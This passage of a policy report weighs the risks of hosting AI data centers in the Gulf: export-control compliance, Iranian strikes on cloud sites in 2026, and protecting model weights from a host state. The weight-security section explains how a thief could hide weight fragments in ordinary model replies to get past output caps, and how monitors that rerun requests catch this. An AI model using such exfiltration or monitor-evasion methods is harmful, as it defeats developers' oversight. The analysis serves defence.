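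The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview that Nvidia's own staff had told him tracking was feasible. Nvidia's November announcement makes the industry's objection hard to defend.

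The Chip Security Act may change less in the Gulf than its supporters expect. The committee's text lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, and pings are only one. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have accepted periodic certifications from an American company that kept secure control of the chips. OpenAI or Oracle might satisfy that option in Abu Dhabi with paperwork. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a cheater would have time to prepare. Commerce would also have up to a year to act, and by then G42 could have filled the first 200 megawatts.

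Location checks would not disable a stolen chip either. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points out that under its text the bill cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing. A failed ping would give investigators a lead, but someone would still have to check in person.

### Customers and logs

Finding a barred remote customer starts with tracing its ultimate owners, as exporters already have to do for a chip's buyer. Some in the industry were unsure of that duty for a year because they didn't know whether the limits on Chinese subsidiaries abroad had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that they had not, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some exporters may have shipped chips to such subsidiaries in good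 faith, and a Gulf data center that bought secondhand equipment could have acquired those chips.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia now requires cloud companies to disclose their clients and each client's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia also wants at least 51 percent of a foreign cloud company's revenue to come from outside China. This threshold limits Nvidia's exposure but does not ensure compliance. A company that rented 49 percent of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi to Chinese customers would meet it but exceed the BIS limit of roughly 200 GB300s more than 150 times over.

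Usage logs provide a second check. The hours that chips spend on customers' jobs, on the operator's own work and idle must add up to the total hours available. Over a month, 64,000 chips have about 47 million chip-hours. An unrecorded rental of 200 chips would use 146,000 chip-hours, or 0.3 percent of the total. An auditor could find a gap of that size, but only with logs that the operator had not edited. A customer who lied about its ownership would leave no gap, because its hours would be recorded under a false name.

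Insiders may be the best source of information on the use of false names and the sharing of know-how. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed a bill in May 2026 to create a whistleblower program for chip smuggling. Such a program would be most useful in the Gulf if it protected foreign employees, whose residence permits often depend on their employer.

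### Whether big sites are easier to police

Supporters of the Gulf projects can rightly argue that physical diversion is easier to watch for at one campus than among hundreds of small buyers. The prosecutions involve intermediaries, who are easier to replace than a national AI company. If G42 diverted a few thousand chips for profit, it would risk its access to perhaps two million. Sampling is also more efficient at large sites, since checking for a 1 percent loss takes barely more work on a campus 25 times as large.

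Chip counts and pings don't detect illegal remote use, because the chips stay in their racks. An illegal rental is also harder to spot among the legal ones on a larger campus. A rental just over the BIS limit would take up about 0.3 percent of the chips in the first 200 megawatts but only about 0.01 percent of those on a 5-gigawatt campus.

The risk depends more on who controls the customer accounts than on the size of the site. If OpenAI uses the whole Stargate UAE cluster, G42 has no spare chips there to rent out, and OpenAI would notice if some went missing. Core42's and Humain's general clouds are riskier because they take outside customers and may sell through resellers. Anyone relying on such a cloud's compliance should ask who verifies each customer's ownership and whether an outsider can compare the customer list with the logs. BIS could insist on these checks for G42 when its approval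 comes up for renewal in April 2027.

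## Protecting the site from military attack

Iranian drones and missiles have knocked out Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain and severely disrupted it in the UAE. In mid-November 2026, more than eight months after the first strikes, Amazon still listed both as major outages, according to Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies the company's status notices. Although the strikes hit ordinary cloud data centers, they are the best evidence of how an AI site in the region would fare in an attack.

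### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1, Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third, in Bahrain, lost power after a drone struck nearby, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the attacks in *Clouds of war* (2026) as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

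In early April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Oracle, Nvidia and G42. A strike hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain a day after the Guards threatened American technology companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. An Iranian video of April 3 then showed satellite imagery of Stargate UAE. W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that Iran threatened to attack the campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

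A ceasefire followed within days but didn't last. American forces bombed targets on the Iranian coast in June after an attack on a commercial ship, then the two sides agreed to stop again, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*. In July Iran attacked Bahrain's data centers four times in a week, according to the conflict monitor ACLED, cited in CFi.CN's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026). Two of the strikes hit a building owned by Bahrain's telephone company that houses Amazon equipment. Iran claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site with cruise missiles. Independent satellite images confirm damage at two sites but not its extent, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Amazon's Bahrain service had been offline since April, so an owner can't assume that a disabled site will be left alone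 while engineers repair it.

By early December the conflict was mostly at sea. The US Navy was blockading Iranian shipping, and Iran said tankers were hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). Pakistan offered on December 4 to host new talks, but Saudi Arabia reported intercepting another missile fired at Riyadh by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*).

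### How long the outages lasted

Amazon's repair estimates for Bahrain kept growing. On the morning of March 2, Amazon expected to restore power in "many hours", and about five hours later in "at least a day", according to the notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). By April 30 the estimate was several months. On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one part of its UAE service. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

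Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of buildings with separate power, so that its services survive the loss of one, but the March strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. Although the third ran normally in early March, by September Amazon counted it as affected too. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took down the whole region.

Customers of banks, payment companies and food-delivery services lost access in the first days. Most businesses then moved to other regions, and those in Bahrain had about a month to do so between the two failures. Some were not allowed to move. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that government agencies, banks and hospitals often have to keep their data inside the country, so rules protecting the data from foreign access kept it within range of the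 drones.

An AI developer would lose less data. A 10-terabyte checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, would take about 13 minutes to copy to another continent over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. A developer who sends one abroad every few hours would therefore lose at most a few hours of training. Emirati government data is a harder case. Estonia solved a similar problem by keeping copies of its state records in Luxembourg under Estonian jurisdiction, and Gulf governments could make similar agreements.

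The larger loss would come from downtime. At the rate calculated earlier, servers for a 1-gigawatt site lose about $430 million in value each month whether they run or not. An eight-month outage would cost about $3.5 billion even if no chips were damaged.

### Disabling a site without destroying its chips

A data center's most fragile parts, such as transformers, switchgear, chillers and dry coolers, stand beside the building or on its roof, where a near miss can wreck them. In Bahrain, Amazon had to repair cooling and power systems at a site that no drone had hit directly.

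Losing the outdoor coolers stops the computers within minutes. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt site holds roughly a million liters. Warming that much water by 10°C absorbs about 42 billion joules, and the computers release 100 million joules every second, so the water warms by that amount in about seven minutes. The chips then shut themselves down to avoid damage. Chips worth billions of dollars would sit idle until someone replaced the coolers.

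Backup power may not help either. After the first UAE strike, the fire department shut off both the power supply and the generators while it fought the fire, and water from the firefighting caused further damage, according to an Amazon notice quoted by 404 Media. Fuel is also a limit, because a 1-gigawatt site running on diesel generators would need about 6 million liters a day, or 200 tanker trucks, at roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour.

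Cutting the network links does no physical damage, but a site that answers users' questions immediately stops serving them. A training run can continue because its data is already on site, though the developer can no longer send checkpoints abroad.

An attacker can also hit a data center's gas, power or water supply instead of the site itself. Hickey and colleagues report that companies across the Gulf energy sector declared force majeure after strikes and the disruption in Hormuz, invoking contract clauses that excuse a supplier from delivering because of events beyond its control. A data center's gas or power supplier could do the same. Abu Dhabi's power supply is also concentrated, with the four Barakah reactors making up more than a fifth of the emirate's capacity. A dry-cooled site can keep running if an attack cuts off its desalinated water, but it needs a larger field of exposed coolers.

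### The redesign in Abu Dhabi

The campus will probably become a network of data centers spread across the UAE, according to four of the six anonymous sources in the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Work on the first phase would continue at the original site with added protection, and the rest would be built elsewhere. G42 responded that the work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review, which doesn't contradict the report. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and dates.

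The original location is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The base's air defenses may also cover the campus, but drones and missiles aimed at the base could land on the campus.

| Defense | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | The rest of the network when one site fails | Each site by itself, and the links between them |
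| Burial, or tunnels in mountains | Chips and stored data | Coolers, power lines, entrances |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Against fragments and near misses | Against a direct hit by a large missile |
| Interceptors and jamming | The whole site, most of the time | Against large salvos |
| Backup power and cooling | Operation after partial damage | Against fire that spreads to the backups |
| Copies abroad | Weights, checkpoints, data | The computing capacity |

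Burying a data center protects its most expensive equipment but may not keep it running, because all the power used underground becomes heat that must be released through equipment on the surface. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Tunnels seem sensible for this data because its survival matters more than uninterrupted service. The UAE's mountains are in the north and east, and most of the country is flat desert.

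Hardening looks affordable next to the cost of the computers. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion, of which about $12 billion pays for everything except servers and networks. If concrete, burial and spare equipment raised that $12 billion by a fifth, the whole project would cost about 6 percent more. The one-fifth increase is an assumption, since nobody has published a budget for hardening.

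For the owner of a data center, the price of an interceptor is better compared with the building it protects than with the drone it destroys. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million and a Shahed drone some tens of thousands of dollars, while 100 megawatts of AI capacity cost about $3.8 billion. The harder problems are that cities and bases also need the limited supply of interceptors, and that some drones will get through. If a defense stops 90 percent of incoming drones, a salvo of 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one through. At 99 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent. Even military sites have not been safe in this war. A drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers.

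Dispersal also makes air defense harder. One set of launchers can cover a compact campus, but ten separate sites would need ten sets or have to share. Dispersal would also give inspectors more places to visit when they check that chips are still in their racks.

### What dispersal costs a training run

Training chips must constantly exchange results, so how practical it is to spread training across sites depends on where the operator divides the work. Inside a rack, a single Blackwell chip exchanges data with its neighbors at up to 14 terabits per second, and no operator could extend that kind of connection between cities.

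Separate sites can each train a full copy of the model and combine their adjustments after every batch. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, the sites would exchange about 2 terabytes per batch. Doing this in two seconds requires 8 terabits per second, which one pair of modern optical fibers can carry. Distance hardly matters, as 100 kilometers adds only a millisecond to the round trip. The approach works, as Google showed by training Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023.

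Dispersing the chips across several sites makes losing all of them much less likely, but it makes small interruptions more likely. If a training run uses five sites and each has a 2 percent chance of being down in a given month, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one of them fails. The operator then has to pause the run or continue with fewer chips. The fiber between the sites becomes another target. If the first gigawatt stays together, as the Reuters sources expect, a developer could still run a very large training job in one place.

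An attack disrupts inference less than training, because an operator can run copies of the model at many sites and send users to a working one. This requires idle capacity elsewhere, and few companies have any while chips are scarce. Users who aren't allowed to send their data abroad would also have to wait for a working site inside the country.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike a building only if it is a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty that contains this definition, but the analysis in Just Security treats the definition as customary law that binds all three.

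Whether a data center is a lawful target depends on how it is used. A cloud company's contract with an army doesn't make its data centers targets, but a building becomes one if it runs the army's planning software or if there is a firm plan to run it there. According to the Just Security analysis, a site does not become a target because a military later adopts a model trained there, but it does if the model is run or updated there during the war. An attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

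On the public evidence, Iran's March strikes probably fail these tests. Iranian state television claimed they were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in enemy operations, but an attacker has to know that before it fires. Nobody has shown that any military used the buildings, and the Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States. Iran may have had information that others lack. The April threat against Stargate UAE has an even weaker legal basis, because it was conditional on an American attack on power plants, which has nothing to do with how anyone uses the campus.

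Lawyers disagree about buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective, and that the attacker need not count damage to the civilian part. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that damage against the military gain. If Iran adopted the American position, an American company that hosted one military customer in Abu Dhabi would lose legal protection for all the servers in the building. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should not count as lawful targets at all, but that governments and operators must also take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

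Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, advise companies to separate military work from civilian work and to publicize the civilian character of their sites, though they concede that full separation is often impractical. Before signing, companies should settle whether the Emirati armed forces will use Stargate UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency to advanced AI models, and those agencies might include the military. Moving military data into mountain sites would help if it actually left the main cluster civilian. The law has not stopped Iran from attacking so far, so the main benefit of a clean separation may be to remove a pretext for attack and strengthen a later legal claim.

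### Insurance, contracts and investors

Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war damage, so an owner needs separate war or political-violence cover. Insurers limit how much they will cover in one place, which makes a single $30 billion cluster hard to insure in full. No insurer appears to have published a price for such cover on Gulf data centers since the strikes.

If a 1-gigawatt site costing $38 billion had a 1 percent chance each year of total loss, the expected loss would be $380 million a year, or 4.3 cents for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. That would cancel out a very generous electricity discount. This rough estimate is pessimistic in assuming total loss, because most attacks would damage only part of a site, but it also leaves out the cost of months without service, which are far more likely than total loss.

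Contracts written before the war may not settle who bears that cost. Hickey and colleagues warn that a general force majeure clause, which covers only unforeseeable events, is weaker when the other side can argue that everyone knew the danger. Since March 2026, Iranian drone attacks have been foreseeable to anyone signing a lease in the Gulf, so a new lease should name war explicitly. It should also state how long an outage must last before the customer may leave, and whether the customer owes rent in the meantime.

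Investment treaties offer another route to compensation. They typically require the host government to take reasonable care to protect foreign property, but not to guarantee its safety, and many contain exceptions for national security. The United States has such a treaty with Bahrain but none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so American companies in those two countries would have to rely on their contracts or invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host government.

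So far the projects are going ahead. In September Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, and Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to a Bloomberg report in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). MGX raised $49 billion in July for AI deals, though it can spend that anywhere. Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi data centers would open to customers in November. Microsoft's decision is better evidence than Khazna's statement because Microsoft could have gone elsewhere, while Khazna builds the data centers. The same is true of Nebius's preliminary agreement at Oxagon, which came after the strikes.

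Other evidence suggests that some companies and investors are cautious. Amazon now plans up to 50 megawatts for its first AI zone in Saudi Arabia by 2028. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 22,000 chips, a seventh of the 150,000 announced for Riyadh in 2025. More could follow, and the war may not be the reason for the smaller number. OpenAI has cut back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites. An adviser to data center operators in the region told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred but international ones were split, with some waiting to see what happens. In the same report, Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf could end up with expensive buildings with no servers.

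## Protecting model weights under a foreign host

Theft of a model's weights is harder to detect than a drone strike because the data center keeps running, and the developer may never find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Spies and criminals want the weights wherever they are stored, so assessing a Gulf site requires separating the risks any data center faces from those that come with the host country.

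### What the location adds

| Route to the weights | At an American site | What changes in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | An intruder has to get past the guards | The host's police can order the guards aside |
| Staff and contractors | The developer can check most people's records | Other governments hold many of the records |
| Building owner | Usually an American company | In Abu Dhabi, part of the national AI champion |
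| Utilities | Private or local companies | Mostly state companies |
| Legal compulsion | US courts and agencies | The host's courts and agencies as well |
| Intelligence services | Foreign ones have to hide from the FBI | The host's own service works at home |

Insiders are a problem in both places. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). OpenAI says it lost no weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government was involved, and no court has ruled on the charge.

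The company that constructs a data center has an opportunity to tamper with it that a later intruder lacks. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 security experts, warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. They can also measure a machine's power draw or radio emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. The classic case of tampering during construction is the US embassy in Moscow, where American officials stopped work in 1985 after finding listening devices built into the structure. In Abu Dhabi, Khazna has already finished the first two buildings, so a developer that wanted its own inspectors there during construction could now only search the finished buildings.

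Sharing a building with other companies gives attackers another way to reach the hardware. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe data centers where American and Chinese companies rent racks in the same room and short-term local contractors constantly swap the servers. They argue that tampering is much easier overseas, away from American oversight. Abu Dhabi has an advantage here because a campus reserved for approved companies should have fewer unknown tenants than the commercial buildings they describe.

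A host government can also demand access. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that even close allies have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. G42 would find it hard to refuse such an order because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, has also served as the UAE's national security adviser.

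The host has strong reasons not to steal model weights. G42 would be risking its chip supply, and the UAE can already buy access to American models. The threat of losing chips would deter the host less if relations broke down and it expected to lose them anyway. In ordinary times, the more likely thief is a third country such as China, whose spies might find it easier to recruit a technician in the Gulf than in Texas.

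### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) was a report for the research institute RAND. According to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, the report identifies 38 distinct types of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each. It then defines five levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives short definitions:

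| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

The levels rank attackers by resources and skill, which makes a host hard to place. The UAE's intelligence service has far fewer hackers than China's, but it needs less skill to reach a machine in Abu Dhabi. The same design may therefore reach SL4 in Virginia but not in the Gulf.

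*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the top level of the scale. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and is meant to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on steps that take years, such as building construction and chip design. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five similar levels for research methods, which are harder to contain than weights because an engineer can pass some of them on in a brief conversation.

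### Where the leading developers stand

No leading developer says that its weights are safe from a determined state. Anthropic adopted its current standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company's policy history, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records that it narrowed the standard that same month to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The broader exclusion puts ASL-3 somewhat below SL3 by RAND's definitions.

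Anthropic repeated the limit in August 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. State attackers who use previously unknown software flaws are out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop them. It also expects the problem to grow as developers add computing from providers whose security varies, as they would with a new Gulf site.

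Google's framework uses RAND's security-level scale. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) reports that the April 2026 version sets a target of "Security Level 2+" against misuse, meaning SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The previous version reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. These levels are targets and don't show what security Google has achieved.

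Anthropic added physical security to the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* only in October 2026, as it began to build its own data centers, and set a target date of July 2027. It had already built a prototype of an extremely secure working environment, including networks isolated from the outside, but without matching physical controls. In May it had doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years.

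### Encrypting the weights until they reach the chip

The most promising protection against a host is to make sure that nobody at the site ever holds a readable copy. Encrypted computing, usually called confidential computing, works in four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends only the encrypted file to the site.
2. Each chip has a secret key from the factory. The chip uses it to sign a report of its identity and the software it is running, a step called remote attestation.
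3. The developer's server in the United States checks the report against an approved list and, if it matches, sends the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights internally, does its calculations, and encrypts data before sending it out.

If this works, neither an Emirati court order to G42 nor a stolen disk would yield usable weights. The developer could also stop issuing keys if the host seized the site.

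Current chips do not fully protect model weights from a foreign host. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the Gulf is buying now, depends on the server's main processor, and that the makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. A foreign host has time alone with the hardware, so it has the opportunity for such attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could extract the weights by combining several operations that are each permitted on their own.

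*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for dedicated hardware to protect weights where today's encrypted computing is not enough. Chip features take years to develop, so the chips for the first Abu Dhabi buildings will not have this hardware.

### Guarding the machines and the people

Since someone with tools and time can break into the chips, the developer also has to control who gets near them. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting weights in "enclaves", isolated areas that run only approved software, inside buildings that follow US rules for handling secrets. Their draft calls for entry chambers that stop one person from following another in, metal shielding around the racks, and two cleared people for any unescorted work.

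An American-run hall in Abu Dhabi could meet much of that specification. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that American companies should run cloud services abroad instead of only selling the hardware, and it considers such services more secure. But a commercial data center normally has no diplomatic immunity, so the host's police can enter lawfully. An American-run hall would protect the weights from dishonest staff and visiting spies, but it would not prevent a raid by the host, though it would make one conspicuous.

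Staffing is a daily security problem. If 3 percent of the 64,000 chips in the first 200 megawatts failed each year, an assumed rate, technicians would replace about five a day. Each repair means opening a server, and the failed part should not leave the building intact. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with the deepest background checks for those closest to the weights, and acknowledges that a private company's checks may not be enough without government help. At a Gulf site, the government with the best records on a local employee is often the one the developer is worried about. Flying in American technicians would avoid this problem, but they would still need visas from the host government.

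### Limiting the data that leaves

Model weights are easier to guard than ideas because they take up so much storage. A model with a trillion weights fills about 2 terabytes, so a site can slow theft over a network by limiting how much data it lets out. Physical searches still matter because 2 terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The text that users receive is tiny by comparison. If each of the 890 racks in the first two buildings produced 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, the whole site would send out about 356 megabytes of text a second.

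| Outgoing data allowed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| Link for training across two sites (8 terabits a second) | 2 seconds |
| Ordinary fast link (100 gigabits a second) | Under 3 minutes |
| All the text from 890 racks | About 1.6 hours |
| The text from one rack | 58 days |
| 0.1 percent of the text from 890 racks | 65 days |

A cap on the whole site's outgoing data is therefore weak by itself. A thief who controlled every rack could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies and send out the full set within hours. Caps on single racks help only if the thief controls few of them. A thief could also compress the weights to a half or a quarter of their size, which would shorten all these times.

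*Verifying LLM Inference* proposes to close this gap by checking the replies themselves. A trusted computer can rerun a sample of requests on the same model and flag replies the model would not have produced, which leaves little room for hidden data. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks live replies this way. The checking computer has to be out of the host's reach, or the host could tamper with it.

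Limits on outgoing data make it harder to protect a training run against missiles, because training across several sites or sending a copy abroad every few hours requires fast connections out of the building. The SL5 draft keeps each enclave in one building and requires encrypted physical drives for large transfers. It leaves open whether even well-encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. Flying out a 10-terabyte copy of a training run each day would comply with the draft, but a strike could still destroy up to a day or two of work. Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the country, as officials are considering, would make it even harder to train a frontier model in a single building.

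### Training, inference and older models

What a compromise would cost depends mostly on what runs at the site.

| Use of the site | What a thief would get | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | An unreleased model, its earlier versions, training software and methods | Corrupt the data or the model before anyone uses it |
| Running a current model | One finished model and users' conversations | Alter replies or interrupt the service |
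| Running an older or open-weight model | Users' conversations and any private customization | Alter replies or interrupt the service |

Training is the most dangerous workload to host abroad because a thief could get the model before its public release, along with much of the knowledge needed to build the next one. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of a country's technological lead. Training is also harder to secure because engineers constantly change the software and copies of the model have to leave the site for backup.

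A site that only answers users' questions is much easier to protect. The weights enter once and never have to leave, and the software can stay unchanged for weeks. A theft would still be serious, because the thief could run the model on a single rack and strip out its safeguards. But the model's commercial and strategic value falls as rivals catch up. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If that is even roughly right, much of the harm from a theft would fade within months.

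An open-weight model has no secret weights to steal, so the concerns at a site running one are users' privacy and tampering. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* gives a local example, K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university launched with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras. It is built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Theft of an older closed model matters less than theft of a newer one, but it still matters because the weights carry some of the developer's methods.

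Developers now use a great deal of inference in training and research, for example to generate practice answers that a new model learns from. An "inference-only" site could therefore hold an unreleased model. Brookings puts research inference in the same high-risk group as training, so a useful promise would limit the site to released models.

The owners of the Gulf projects have said little about this:

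- **Stargate UAE.** OpenAI and G42 do not appear to have ruled out training. The Commerce Department's emphasis on nearby users suggests inference, but at 40 percent of peak speed the roughly 64,000 chips in the first 200 megawatts could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the repealed export control on weights, in about 18 days.
- **Humain.** Its running cloud serves Saudi ministries and companies, which suggests inference on a small scale. Its owners have not named the models that the larger sites will run.
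- **xAI and Amazon in Saudi Arabia.** The announcements give megawatts and chip numbers without saying whether xAI will train its models there. Amazon's customers will presumably choose their own uses.

### Can a Gulf site match an American one?

Supporters of foreign hosting can point to weak security at home. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report finding that neither existing data centers nor AI companies could keep weights from state-level attackers. IAPS adds that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023. Frontier weights also already sit in other companies' buildings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where its models run.

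The Gulf's one real advantage is that its sites are new. IAPS finds it simpler and cheaper to design security in than to add it later, so a purpose-built hall in Abu Dhabi could be more secure than a ten-year-old building in Virginia. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, favors continuing to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers if they come with safeguards.

Opponents reply that a host state is a different kind of threat. IAPS expects sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable, and The Cipher Brief reports that security hawks in both American parties fear a "backdoor" from the Gulf to China. They argue mostly from geography and past espionage. Nobody has shown that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has stolen weights or helped anyone else steal them. This is only weakly reassuring, because few frontier weights have been there to steal and a careful theft would be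 hard to detect.

The supporters' comparison also omits the fact that every additional site holding the weights gives thieves another chance. If ten American sites each had a 2 percent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 18 percent. An eleventh, equally secure site would raise it to 20 percent, and one with a 5 percent chance would raise it to 22 percent. These percentages are invented to illustrate that a Gulf site adds risk even if it is as secure as an American one. The added risk may be modest for a model already running in many places, but it would be a large share of the total for a model that exists at only one or two sites, such as one still in training.

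On the evidence so far, running released models in the Gulf is defensible if the developer holds the keys and its own staff handle the machines. Training a frontier model there is much harder to defend until chips can resist physical attack. Both conclusions fit Brookings's argument that the answer depends on the work, the country and who operates the site. Brookings rates a site run by an American cloud company differently from one run by a foreign company. By that standard, Stargate UAE needs a clearer explanation of who may open the racks, because G42 will likely own the chips while OpenAI uses them.

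G42 could supply part of it. The SL5 draft is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalog that G42 says its controls align with. An outside assessor could check the Abu Dhabi buildings against both documents and publish which controls they meet.

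## Working out who has leverage over whom

A host country that could raid a data center or cut off its power may choose not to, mostly because of what it would lose. Research on foreign investment has a standard account of how leverage shifts after construction. Gulf data centers differ from that account in ways that mostly favor the American side.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, and Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before building, an investor can choose among countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the investor has sunk its money into a mine, it can't leave without losing the mine. The host sees the profits go abroad, learns to run the industry itself, and demands a larger share, through anything from higher taxes to seizure.

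Chile nationalized the American copper companies Kennecott and Anaconda in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and recovered nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no local allies and got nothing.

Manufacturers have usually kept the terms they negotiated, especially in high technology, because the host country still needed their next product. The Mexican government had the most leverage when foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market, and lost some of it once local suppliers depended on them. Eden and her co-authors conclude that an investor's leverage need not weaken over time if it keeps supplying new technology.

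### Why a Gulf data center is different

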